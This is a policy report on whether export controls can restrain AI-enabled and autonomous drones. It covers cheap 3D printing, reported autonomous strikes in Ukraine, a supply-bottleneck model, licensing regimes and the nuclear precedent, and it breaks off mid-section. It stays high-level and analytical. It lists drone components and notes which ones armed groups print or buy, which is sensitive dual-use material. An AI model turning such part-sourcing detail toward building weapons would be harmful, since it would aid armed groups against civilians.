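# Distributed manufacturing and the limits of controlling autonomous weapons proliferation

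## The claim that autonomous weapons can no longer be controlled

Distributed manufacturing is production at many small sites near the user instead of in a few factories. Its best-known tool is additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, which builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. The first printers date from the 1980s. They came into general use only after early patents expired and prices fell, according to Grand-Clément and Reinertsen's *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment*, a 2026 primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Meanwhile, roboticists routinely published their software, including programs that keep a small drone stable in the air and guide it to a destination.

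Both developments have made some weapons easier to build. In Myanmar, non-state armed groups print small arms, munitions and some structural parts for drones. In Ukraine, both armies rely on the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using video from its onboard camera and often crashes into the target.

Governments have used export controls for decades to try to slow the spread of weapons. These controls require sellers to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Some writers have concluded that such controls can no longer contain drones that navigate and aim using artificial intelligence, because 3D printers are cheap and the software is free. Whether they are right depends on what goes into such a drone and what the controls are expected to achieve.

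### Remote control, terminal guidance and full autonomy

The word "autonomous" is used broadly in this debate. An AI-enabled weapon uses machine learning for some function, such as navigation or target tracking, whether or not a person chooses the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

In practice, levels of autonomy in small drones differ in when the pilot's work ends. Under remote control, the pilot watches the video feed and steers until impact, over a radio link that the enemy can jam. With terminal guidance, a person has usually chosen the target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch even if the link fails. Under full autonomy, people pick an area and launch the drone, and software does the rest, including choosing the target.

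Most of the evidence on cheap drones concerns remote control and terminal guidance. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a study of why rivals fail to restrain themselves, observes that human pilots fly most drones in the Russia-Ukraine war. It also distinguishes autonomous navigation and terminal guidance from the autonomous decision to select and engage a target.

Full autonomy exists in a handful of reported cases. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten drones killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026) summarizes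 New York Times reporting that operators had sent the drone towards the area and that, according to Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage, the onboard system picked the object to hit.

There will probably be more autonomous weapons. According to an article in UnHerd, a British magazine, militaries are investing in drones that choose their own targets because the enemy can jam the radio link and attack pilots near the front. Autonomy matters for control because it mostly removes a constraint on drone builders, who can otherwise run short of pilots.

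### The argument and who makes it

Set out in steps, the claim looks like this:

1. Printers are everywhere, and people buy them for ordinary civilian reasons.
2. Weapon designs and guidance software are files, and files copy at almost no cost.
3. Whatever a printer and a download cannot supply, a builder can buy lawfully as civilian goods.
4. An export licence can stop only what crosses a border.

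It follows that nothing a licence could stop needs to cross a border at all.

T.X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, made an early case for the first step. Hammes (2015), in *3-D Printing Will Disrupt the World in Ways We Can Barely Imagine*, reported that University of Virginia researchers had printed a drone in a day and made it autonomous with an Android phone, for $2,500 in all. He reasoned that if printers reached the speeds their makers then hoped for, a factory with 100 of them and enough raw material could make 10,000 autonomous drones a day. A month later, Hammes (2016), in *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*, argued more broadly that the convergence of printing, robotics and AI was giving small political entities much greater capabilities.

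The second step has the best historical support. The United States once classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway, through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the restrictions. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on advanced AI, repeats the usual lesson that such controls work poorly on anything people can copy and share almost for free. An intangible technology transfer moves design files, software or know-how across a border without a physical shipment. Many controls formally cover these transfers, but officials find an email much harder to detect than a crate. But encryption is an imperfect parallel for a drone, because an encryption program needs only a computer, which its user already owns, whereas guidance software is useless until somebody builds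 an aircraft to carry it.

The third step therefore matters, though writers on printing often pass over it. Hammes assumed sufficient raw materials and did not discuss motors or batteries. Later writers have made the case more carefully. Paddy Ginn, writing in 2026 for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, points out that a builder may lawfully acquire motors, batteries, processors and communications modules from different suppliers and then assemble them into a weapon. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 focuses on identifiable weapons and tangible components, so it does not account for systems of this kind. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, contrast robotics with nuclear and biological weapons, which only a few well-resourced actors can produce. They argue that open designs, open software and off-the-shelf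 parts put do-it-yourself mobile weapons "within the reach of any motivated individual or group".

Some authors state the conclusion without qualification, but they disagree about what policy should follow from it. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), the ethicist Wendell Wallach wrote that builders will find such weapons easy to assemble from civilian technology, and that their spread to non-state actors therefore "cannot be effectively stopped". He still wants a ban. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* argues against one from nearly the same premise, that the technology can no longer be contained. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has also relied on this premise. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* quotes an open letter from the institute predicting that autonomous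 weapons "will become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

The political scientist Michael Horowitz sometimes comes close to this view. Horowitz (2017) called aircraft a ubiquitous technology that export regimes cannot control, but he was criticizing one regime in particular, the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among states to restrict missile exports that judged drones by range and payload standards designed for missiles. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he speaks of an era of "precise mass", in which AI, old precision-guidance technology and commercial manufacturing together put accurate weapons within reach of essentially any country.

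Some writers make the more cautious claim that controls have weakened. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen see a potential for export controls and sanctions to erode, because regulators designed both mainly around physical goods and international transfers. Veillon (2026), in *From Filament to Firepower*, uses the example of 3D-printed guns to argue that suppression cannot keep pace with replication, and that governments should shift from preventing access to "imposing friction" on design networks and material inputs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, sees no practical way to stop the code from spreading and no obvious way to stop small numbers of home-made weapons. But he thinks states can act against very large numbers, by working through the makers of civilian drones and watching for people who stockpile components.

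Speakers at a meeting that UNIDIR (2026) convened in February warned against overstating the reach of 3D printing, which contributes mainly components to weapons. Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers studying how the United States might adopt military AI in a major war concluded that mass-producing autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components that do not yet exist. If the Pentagon cannot easily do without those suppliers, a militia with 3D printers presumably cannot either. However, this dependence gives leverage to China before it gives any to Washington.

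Skill is another obstacle. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that war zones pass on tacit knowledge, learned by doing, about how to use a weapon under real conditions and get past countermeasures, which open-source channels cannot pass on. Some armed groups don't need to build anything. Russell cites a UN finding that non-state actors in Libya received the Turkish Kargu drone, whose maker advertised an autonomous strike capability, and that fighters used it there in 2020 despite an arms embargo. In that case a finished weapon crossed a border, and a government could have stopped it.

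Wallach treats lethal autonomy as a set of features that engineers can add to many, if not all, weapon systems. By contrast, The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* argues that the risk of proliferation falls, probably drastically, where nobody can meaningfully separate the autonomy from the weapon as a whole. Each view may be right about different machines. Software that runs on a general-purpose board in a cheap drone will move easily to another cheap drone, but software that depends on one manufacturer's sensors and airframe will not.

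### The parts of a drone and the scarcest-part rule

A small armed drone needs a frame, motors, a battery, electronics, sensors, software, an explosive charge and an operator. The electronics include the flight controller, a small circuit board that runs software to keep the drone stable and carry out commands. A builder can print the frame and download the software. Printers can also make some other parts, but the builder mostly obtains the motors, battery, electronics, sensors and charge as physical goods made by others, and the operator has to learn the job.

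Nobody can fly a four-motor drone on three motors, and this puts a ceiling on output. For each part, divide the supply by the number that one drone needs. The smallest of the results is the largest number of drones that the builder can finish:

D ≤ minimum over all parts i of (Sᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

D is the number of drones in a given period, Sᵢ is the supply of part i in that period, including stocks, and nᵢ is the number of that part in each drone.

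An example with invented figures illustrates the rule. A builder has 200,000 motors and frames for 100,000 drones, and each drone needs four motors. The motors are enough for only 50,000 drones, so printing more frames would not raise output. If the authorities seized 40,000 frames, output would not fall, because the remaining 60,000 would still be more than the builder could use. If they seized 40,000 motors instead, output would fall by 10,000 drones.

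Hammes's factory illustrates the rule. To finish 10,000 drones a day, it would need at least 10,000 motors, 10,000 batteries and 10,000 explosive charges daily, in addition to its printers. If the drones followed the Virginia pattern, it would also need 10,000 phones a day, or about 3.65 million a year. Faster printing would increase the supply of frames but not of these other components.

The rule gives only a maximum, and defective parts or parts in the wrong place will keep real output below it. It also holds only for a given design, so a builder who finds a way to use fewer of the scarce part raises the maximum. And it hardly constrains anyone who wants only a few drones. Ten drones of the kind in the example need forty motors, which is one reason to accept Russell's view that small numbers cannot be controlled.

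Operators fit the rule differently, because one pilot flies many drones. Suppose, again for illustration, that a group has 100 trained pilots who can each fly 20 attacks a month. It can then use at most 2,000 drones a month, however many it has in stock. Full autonomy removes most of that limit. Russell makes this point in warning that a small terrorist group can deploy only a few remotely piloted weapons but a very large number of autonomous ones. The group still needs motors and other parts, though, so once pilots are no longer scarce, the number of drones it can use depends more on hardware than it did before.

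### When a part is a chokepoint, and what a control can do

Governments may be unable to control even the scarcest part. A chokepoint is an input that a weapon needs, that few suppliers make, that is hard to replace, and that governments can control. To control it, officials must be able to tell the item from civilian goods and detect its movement.

The number of makers matters because a buyer refused by one supplier will try another. It also matters which governments those makers answer to. How hard an input is to replace depends partly on time. Almost any input can eventually be replaced, but the Carnegie researchers note that money and urgency cannot solve some industrial problems quickly, and in a war a year's shortage can be decisive.

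Many drone parts do badly on the third test because they are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. The same motor can drive a racing drone or an attack drone. The US Commerce Department faced the same problem with whole aircraft. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls Alongside Presidents New Tariffs* (2026), the department lifted restrictions on widely available commercial capabilities to concentrate on drones that raise more serious security concerns. Uranium does much better on this test, and Russell cites the detailed American rules on how much of it an individual may buy or possess.

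Ginn compares the visibility of drones with that of Kalashnikov rifles. A Kalashnikov's receiver, its core component, carries a serial number that lets investigators trace the rifle across decades. A drone has no permanent identity, because its owner can replace the frame, the flight controller, the radio and the software one at a time. Software is even harder to see. Wallach says a lethal robot may differ from a harmless one by a few lines of code or a switch, which the owner could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards.

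A control that reaches the items it targets can have several results. It can prevent a buyer from getting a weapon, or only delay it. It can limit a group that wanted thousands of drones to dozens. It can make the weapon more expensive, harder to get or lower in quality. It can also expose the buyer, who has to either approach suppliers and fill in forms or do something conspicuous to avoid them.

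The claim that autonomous weapons can no longer be controlled usually rests on evidence about prevention. Veillon's account of printed guns shows that control can cause useful delay even when it prevents very little. Files that authorities take down can reappear within hours. But lawsuits against the people who curate the designs push users towards less reliable channels, slow the development of good models and create opportunities for monitoring, and Veillon considers the delay worthwhile.

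Larger-scale production tends to be easier to detect. An order for 40 motors could pass for a flying club's, but an order for 40,000 could not. Russell proposes that intelligence services watch for such accumulation and for any attempt to set up an assembly line.

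## How export controls work and what they have achieved

Export licensing lets governments see large orders, such as one for 40,000 motors, before the goods leave, and refuse some of them. Governments built the system around conventional arms, nuclear equipment and missiles, and it still fits those goods better than it fits small drones.

### One application, from control list to customs

Most exports need no licence. Whether a sale needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and the exporter has to check all of these. Suppose an American company wants to sell a mapping drone that can fly for four hours to a survey firm in Kenya.

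The company first checks two control lists for the drone. The State Department keeps one for weapons and other military equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the other, which consists mainly of dual-use goods but has a strict category for less sensitive military aircraft. According to the law firm Steptoe, an exporter should consider that category if the maker added any feature for a military customer, however minor, that civilian models lack. The mapping drone has no such feature, so the company turns to the entry for civilian drones.

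That entry sets a control-list threshold, the performance level above which an item needs an export licence. For civilian drones, the threshold is based mainly on endurance, or time in the air. An interim rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, requires exporters to calculate endurance for standard air conditions at sea level with no wind. The threshold has been three hours since August 2026, so the mapping drone exceeds it. Drones above the threshold need a licence for export to every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, although an exception covers many sales to other close allies, a group that does not include Kenya.

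Missile-technology controls also apply to any drone that can fly at least 300 km, whatever it carries. At a steady 60 km/h, the mapping drone would cover 240 km in four hours and stay below that threshold. At 80 km/h, it would cover 320 km and face both sets of controls.

The company then applies, naming the buyer, any intermediaries and the purpose of the sale. Officials compare the names with lists of restricted parties and ask whether the order makes sense, for example whether the firm makes maps and has work for a drone that can fly for four hours. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists the factors they also weigh for missile-related items, including the recipient state's missile and space programmes and the risk that terrorists will get the goods. The recipient's government may have to promise that nobody will modify,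 copy or pass on the items without consent.

Commerce officials usually consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy before they approve or refuse an application. They can attach conditions, such as a ban on reselling the drones. The company files an electronic export declaration and keeps its records for five years, and American officials may later visit the buyer to check that the drones are still there. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

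These powers most affect the exporter, who has premises, a bank account and a business to lose. A buyer who drives the drone across a land border and resells it may risk little more than being blacklisted.

### Unlisted goods and files

No list can name every useful item, so governments add catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item when its expected use or user is of concern. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, for instance, must require authorization for any unlisted item once they have told the exporter that it may be meant for delivering nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. EU law has a similar rule that also covers goods for military use in countries under an arms embargo.

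A catch-all control works only if officials know something about the buyer and warn the exporter, or the exporter recognizes the warning signs unaided. A firm that sells a special alloy to twenty customers can recognize them, but one that sells hobby motors to thousands of strangers through an online marketplace mostly cannot, because a militia's purchasing agent will look like any other customer. Kolja Brockmann, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), suggested in *Additive Manufacturing for Missiles and Other Uncrewed Delivery Systems* (2021) that governments share more information about attempted purchases and about their own uses of catch-all controls. Brockmann was writing about missile programmes, but the suggestion applies to drones as well.

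Licensing also covers intangible technology transfers. Engineers may need a licence to email controlled drawings abroad, put them on a server for foreign colleagues or teach those colleagues how to use them, just as they would to post them. American rules go further and treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

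Officials rarely see any of this happen, so they rely on companies and universities to classify their own data, restrict access and keep logs for auditors. This works tolerably well for an aerospace firm with its own secrets to protect, but it does nothing about a volunteer who posts a design anonymously, and published software is generally exempt anyway. Brockmann points out that 3D printing makes the old problem worse, because a machine that builds automatically from a file may reduce the expertise its user needs. The missile regime's members began discussing this in 2013 and publicly called it a "major challenge" in 2016. By 2021 they had not agreed on any new control-list entries for 3D printing, although the EU added some items for additive manufacturing to its own list in 2026.

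### Four international instruments

Refusing an export licence achieves little if the buyer can get the same goods from another country, so governments coordinate their controls. Four instruments matter most for drones.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on common control lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 members, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India and Türkiye, but not China. Each member applies the lists through its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

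The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) dates from 1987 and has 35 members. It sorts goods into two categories. Category I includes complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members are supposed to approve these exports only rarely, whatever their purpose. Category II includes dual-use components and any other complete drone with a range of at least 300 km. Members decide on Category II exports case by case. They have also agreed that if one member refuses a particular sale, the others should refuse it too.

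The EU Dual-Use Regulation is legally binding on exporters in all 27 member states. Its list combines the entries that governments agree on in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the MTCR and two similar groups, one for nuclear goods and one for chemical and biological goods.

The Arms Trade Treaty is also legally binding, and it had 118 parties in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026). The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined. Parties must assess the risks before they authorize an arms export and must try to prevent diversion, in which weapons end up with unauthorized users. The treaty governs transfers (export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering) but not manufacture, so it does not cover a group that buys parts in local shops and builds drones in a workshop.

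| Instrument | Members | Binding force | Coverage of small drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states, including Russia but not China | Political commitment, decisions by consensus | Civilian drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, above an endurance threshold; some sensors |
| MTCR | 35 states | Political commitment, decisions by consensus | Very little: complete drones only from a 300 km range, apart from some spraying drones |
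| EU Dual-Use Regulation | 27 EU states | Law | As in Wassenaar and the MTCR, plus catch-all controls |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 118 states | Treaty law | Finished weapons in its listed categories; not consumer drones or their manufacture |

The Wassenaar threshold for endurance has been one hour, or half an hour for drones that can cope with strong gusts. An FPV drone typically flies for well under half an hour, and its range is far below 300 km. The lists scarcely covered such drones, so their spread to armies and militias was not a failure of the lists. Controlling the parts might be useful, but a government would have to persuade other governments to join in.

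That has become harder inside Wassenaar. The arrangement succeeded COCOM, the Cold War body through which Western states kept technology from the Soviet bloc. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* recounts that the governments designing the successor agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the global high-technology market. Russia therefore entered as a full member, and every member has a veto. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used its veto to stop several additions to the control list, according to SIPRI. It has also blocked new members. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) quotes a government document in which Montenegro complained that Russia had obstructed its entry although it met all the conditions.

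A growing number of states, and the EU, have bypassed the veto by putting the blocked items on their own lists. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the EU's September 2026 update combined changes the groups had formally agreed in 2025 with further commitments that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar. American and European officials have also discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia. WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, reported the idea along with complaints that the arrangement needs unanimity and holds only one plenary a year. Russia could presumably veto its own exclusion, so the other members would have to set up a new body alongside the existing one.

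At the 2025 plenary the members still updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The chair reported no change to the entry on drones. Listing the motors or batteries of small drones would need the consent of a government whose army uses such drones in enormous numbers, and it would not bind China, where manufacturers produce most of these parts.

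### The nuclear and missile record

Export controls have their longest record with nuclear weapons. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls.

Abdul Qadeer Khan showed how a buyer could get past export controls. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of who made the parts. Pakistan then bought what it needed piece by piece from European firms, often choosing items that export control lists did not then name. Khan later used the same purchasing network to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network used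 a trading hub in Dubai and had centrifuge parts made to order in Malaysia, which then had weak export controls.

Intelligence services, not licensing offices, uncovered the Libyan deal. They had been following the network, and in October 2003 the authorities diverted a ship called the BBC China to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television the following February. Although Iran, North Korea and Libya had much the same supplier, only Iran and North Korea built working plants. Libya spent heavily but never came close, because it lacked the engineers to make the parts work together.

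The Brazilian navy developed its own centrifuges in the 1980s without Khan's help. The physicist R. Scott Kemp studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many states, including developing ones, could build simple centrifuges without the kind of foreign help that export controls can stop. On this view, nuclear weapons have spread slowly mainly because few governments want them. Germany and Japan, for example, have had the skills to build them for decades but have not done so.

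*Botching the Bomb* (2012), by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, counts seven countries that started dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All of them succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and they had needed about 17 years on average. Hymans attributes the difference to bad management, above all by authoritarian rulers who interfered with their own scientists, rather than to export controls, which became much stricter in the 1970s. The later average is based on only three countries, so the comparison is rough.

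However, Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, found that states which received sensitive nuclear assistance, such as help with enrichment, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states which did not. This suggests that withholding such help should also make a difference. Lisa Langdon Koch, in *Frustration and Delay* (2019), argued that controls delayed programmes even when they did not end them, by pushing states on to slower and less reliable routes. Her argument is compatible with Hymans's account, because a state that cannot buy a plant has to build one, and the quality of its own organization then decides how long that takes. Supply controls probably lengthened many programmes, but nobody has been able to separate the delay they caused from the delay caused by poor management, changes of policy and diplomatic pressure.

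The missile record is shorter and more favourable. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for dismantling much of the regime but credits it with raising costs, slowing programmes and in a few cases helping to roll them back. It names Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. In the early 1990s Russia agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to make them. In 1993, under American pressure that invoked the MTCR, Russia cut the deal to finished engines without the technology. India did not successfully fly a rocket with its own cryogenic engine until 2014. The control plainly slowed India down, though the Indian programme's own failures account for some of those two decades.

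CSIS attributes the early success to conditions that no longer hold. The United States and its allies dominated the relevant industries, concentrated on a few problems such as Soviet Scud missiles, and saw the matter as urgent because of its link to nuclear weapons. Since then, Iran and North Korea, both former targets of the regime, have learned enough to supply Russia with drones and missiles.

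The regime's thresholds date from the same period. A Pentagon working group arrived at them in 1983, according to an account by Richard Speier that CSIS reproduces. A specialist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. Planners then looked at Korea, the most compact theatre in which they expected such missiles, and judged that a range below about 300 km would be of little interest there. The thresholds were therefore sensible for controlling missiles that could carry a crude nuclear bomb across a small war zone. But no adjustment of the two numbers would cover a drone with a 15 km range and an explosive charge of one or two kilograms without also covering a large part of civil aviation.

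### Easier American drone exports

Successive American governments have concluded that the regime's limits on large drones do more harm than good. The United States began proposing changes to its MTCR partners in 2017, and in 2018 it suggested moving slower drones from Category I to Category II. The partners did not reach agreement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* describes how the Trump administration went ahead alone in July 2020, treating selected drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II, including the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk.

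Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, defended the change in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (New Paradigms Forum). He argued that many drones now met the 500 kg and 300 km definition without posing the nuclear threat that the regime was meant to prevent. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, objected to how the change was made. In *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* (Shephard Media), she reported widespread opposition to the decision among the closest US allies.

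President Biden kept the 2020 policy and loosened the rules further in January 2025, with a memorandum that allowed more exports of Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to certain partners with strong export controls of their own. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, objected that if Washington uses its own discretion, it will find it harder to stop other governments from doing the same for their friends, some of which are American adversaries (Flatoff 2025, *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls*).

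The largest step came on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. According to Reuters (2025), the change opened the way for the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. An official told Reuters that the United States would become the leading drone provider "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (also reported in Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told the news site Common Dreams that the change would be a mistake. The Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* welcomes it but calls for updated nonproliferation standards and strong safeguards.

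CSIS makes the fullest case against the old policy and considers the change far too small. It argues that American refusals to sell encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own industries and opened the market to China, which sells drones without Washington's restrictions on use. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones and no American equivalent. The United States did lose sales, but it is less certain that its refusals created the competitors, since Turkey was fighting Kurdish militants and wanted armed drones that no other country could withhold. The dispute concerns aircraft that cost millions of dollars and go to governments. It matters for small drones only indirectly, because a government that has reinterpreted one shared rule to suit its exporters will have trouble persuading others to accept new ones.

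The Commerce Department's rules apply much more directly to the drones in question. In January 2026 it allowed exporters to send civilian drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence. It expected this change, together with looser rules for some larger drones, to save only about 30 licence applications a year, according to the Federal Register. There may have been so few applications because American firms sold few such drones abroad, or because foreign customers, expecting paperwork, had already bought from somebody else.

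A broader rule followed on 13 August 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes of endurance to three hours and stopped using resistance to wind gusts as a test. Most drones that fly for less than three hours now need no licence for most destinations. *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that officials considered the old control ineffective because knowledge of how to build a drone that flies for an hour or more has spread around the world, with universities teaching it openly and open-source communities sharing it. Officials also thought the control burdened American companies more than their rivals. Public comments on the January rule had been broadly supportive.

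The Bureau accepted much of the argument about the limits of export controls, but drew a narrower conclusion than enthusiasts do. It kept strict controls on any drone, however short its endurance, that carries certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation instruments. Officials reasoned that an adversary could otherwise buy cheap drones and remove the expensive sensors. Arnold & Porter adds that the missile-technology controls on drones with a range of 300 km also remain.

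The rule even tightened one control that affects FPV drones. Drones that can fly out of the operator's sight but stay up for less than half an hour used to fall below the threshold. According to Wilson Sonsini, they are now in the same entry as the rest, which makes them subject to the rules on military users. An exporter who sells them to China, Venezuela or Cambodia, for example, must check that no military user is behind the order. This works like a catch-all control and has the same weakness, since an armed group can order through a shop.

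When a sale no longer needs a licence, officials also stop receiving the application, which told them who wanted the goods and why. A distributor in a third country can now collect American drones that fly for two hours without appearing in a licensing file. That loss may be small because many Chinese firms sell similar drones, but the published reasons for the change mostly concern the burden on exporters and include little about the information officials got from applications.

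On the same day, as Washington was loosening export controls on finished drones, President Trump imposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported drones and components. According to DLA Piper, the findings behind the tariffs include American manufacturers' heavy dependence on foreign motors, speed controllers and lithium-ion batteries. Eight days earlier, China had tightened its own controls on drone exports to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026).

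### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Much of the confidence in supply controls, and much of the pessimism about them, comes from experience with nuclear weapons, which does not carry over directly to weapons made from consumer parts.

The greatest difference is that a nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, while an FPV drone needs no comparable material. Uranium and plutonium of this kind are not sold on the open market, producing them takes a large plant, and international inspectors can account for them by weight. Under the scarcest-part rule, their supply nearly always sets the limit, so governments knew where to concentrate their controls. A drone's scarcest part may be the motor this year and the battery or camera next year, and a builder can often design around the shortage.

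Having to assemble a weapon from parts hinders a missile programme more than it hinders someone building a small drone. Speier's working group wanted to ban exports of complete missiles and the plants that make them, so that a government seeking missiles would have to build them from smaller parts. That was a serious obstacle, and Libya's centrifuges show how hard assembly can be even for a government that already has the parts. People who build small drones normally start from parts, and thousands of hobbyists have learned to do it without a state laboratory.

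Delay also matters differently for drones than for nuclear weapons. Ten extra years gave governments time to change their minds about the bomb, as Brazil did around 1990. Drone makers at war revise their designs within months, so export controls are unlikely to hold them back for a decade. Controls may delay them by a few months, which could matter a great deal at the front even though it would be negligible for a nuclear program.

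Some of the nuclear restraint that people credit to export controls came from political pressure. Nuclear programmes have belonged to a small number of governments with trade, embassies and alliances to lose. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, abandoned their weapons efforts largely because the United States pressured them. Armed groups seeking autonomous weapons are harder to pressure because they have no alliances to threaten and little lawful trade to cut off.

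Partial controls are more useful against drones than against nuclear weapons. A nuclear control that lets a single bomb through has failed disastrously, so officials have had to aim at stopping everything. The damage from cheap drones depends mostly on how many are used. If a control on motors cut an armed group's supply from 5,000 attack drones a month to 500, that would look like defeat by the standard of nuclear controls, which failed to stop Pakistan from getting the bomb, but soldiers and civilians would face 4,500 fewer drones a month.

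## Which weapon parts a 3D printer can make

Controls on motors would cut an armed group's supply of drones only if the group could not make motors itself. 3D printing has already made such controls ineffective for some other parts. The parts a group can print depend on the type of printer, the operators' skill and the finishing work needed after printing.

### From digital file to finished part

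A printed part starts as a drawing in design software, which the maker creates or gets from somebody else. A program called a slicer divides the drawing into thin layers and adds instructions for each one, such as the temperature and the path of the nozzle or laser. The printer follows these instructions. *Additive Manufacturing in the Military Technology Sector* (Suckau, 2025) describes the finishing work, which ranges from removing temporary supports to heating, milling and polishing.

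Slicer settings matter almost as much as the drawing because they affect how well each layer sticks to the one below. The same file can produce a strong part on one machine and a weak one on another.

An international standard lists seven printing processes, but two cover most of the cases here. Desktop printers, which start at about €200, usually melt a plastic thread and lay it down through a moving nozzle. Industrial metal printers often spread a thin layer of metal powder, melt selected areas with a laser or an electron beam, then spread the next layer on top. Most of them need a chamber filled with inert gas, because hot metal reacts with air and some fine powders can catch fire. Suckau puts the price of an industrial machine at more than €100,000. *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Brockmann and Kelley, SIPRI, 2018) mentions models that cost several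 million dollars.

Metal parts also need far more work after printing than plastic ones. According to Brockmann, finishing can take up to 75 per cent of the total processing time for a component that has to meet exact requirements. Anyone making engine parts on a metal printer will therefore also need a furnace, precision machine tools and a way to inspect the result, whereas finishing a plastic drone frame may take only a knife and some sandpaper.

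### What builders print and what they buy

| How builders get the part | Examples | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Print it routinely | Drone frames, canopies, mounts and some propellers; tail fins and casings for small munitions | A desktop printer, plastic and a tested file |
| Print it with costly machines and skilled staff | Small jet engines, parts of rocket engines, missile fins, metal spares for vehicles and guns | A metal printer, finishing equipment and trained operators |
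| Buy it or take it from existing stocks | Electric motors, batteries, chips, cameras, explosives | Specialized factories elsewhere |

The last row describes what builders do today, though printers could eventually make some of what it lists. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen write that printers can make antennas and radio-frequency filters, and that manufacturers can embed circuits and sensors in a part while printing it. Laboratories are also developing printed explosives and rocket propellants. But builders of small drones have little reason to try any of this while they can buy good electronics cheaply.

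Printed engines are further along. The US Army has flown a drone with one (Griessel, 2026, *The US Army Just Flew A Drone With A 3D-Printed Engine*). Such engines may help the makers of larger drones, but FPV drones use electric motors, and a desktop printer cannot make the motors' magnets and copper windings.

### What "entire" means in the UNIDIR primer

In their May 2026 primer, Grand-Clément and Reinertsen make two statements that seem to conflict. They write that printing "is not yet used to manufacture entire weapon systems", but in the same section they write that it can be used "to manufacture entire UAVs" (uncrewed aerial vehicles), from cheap commercial-grade models to sophisticated ones.

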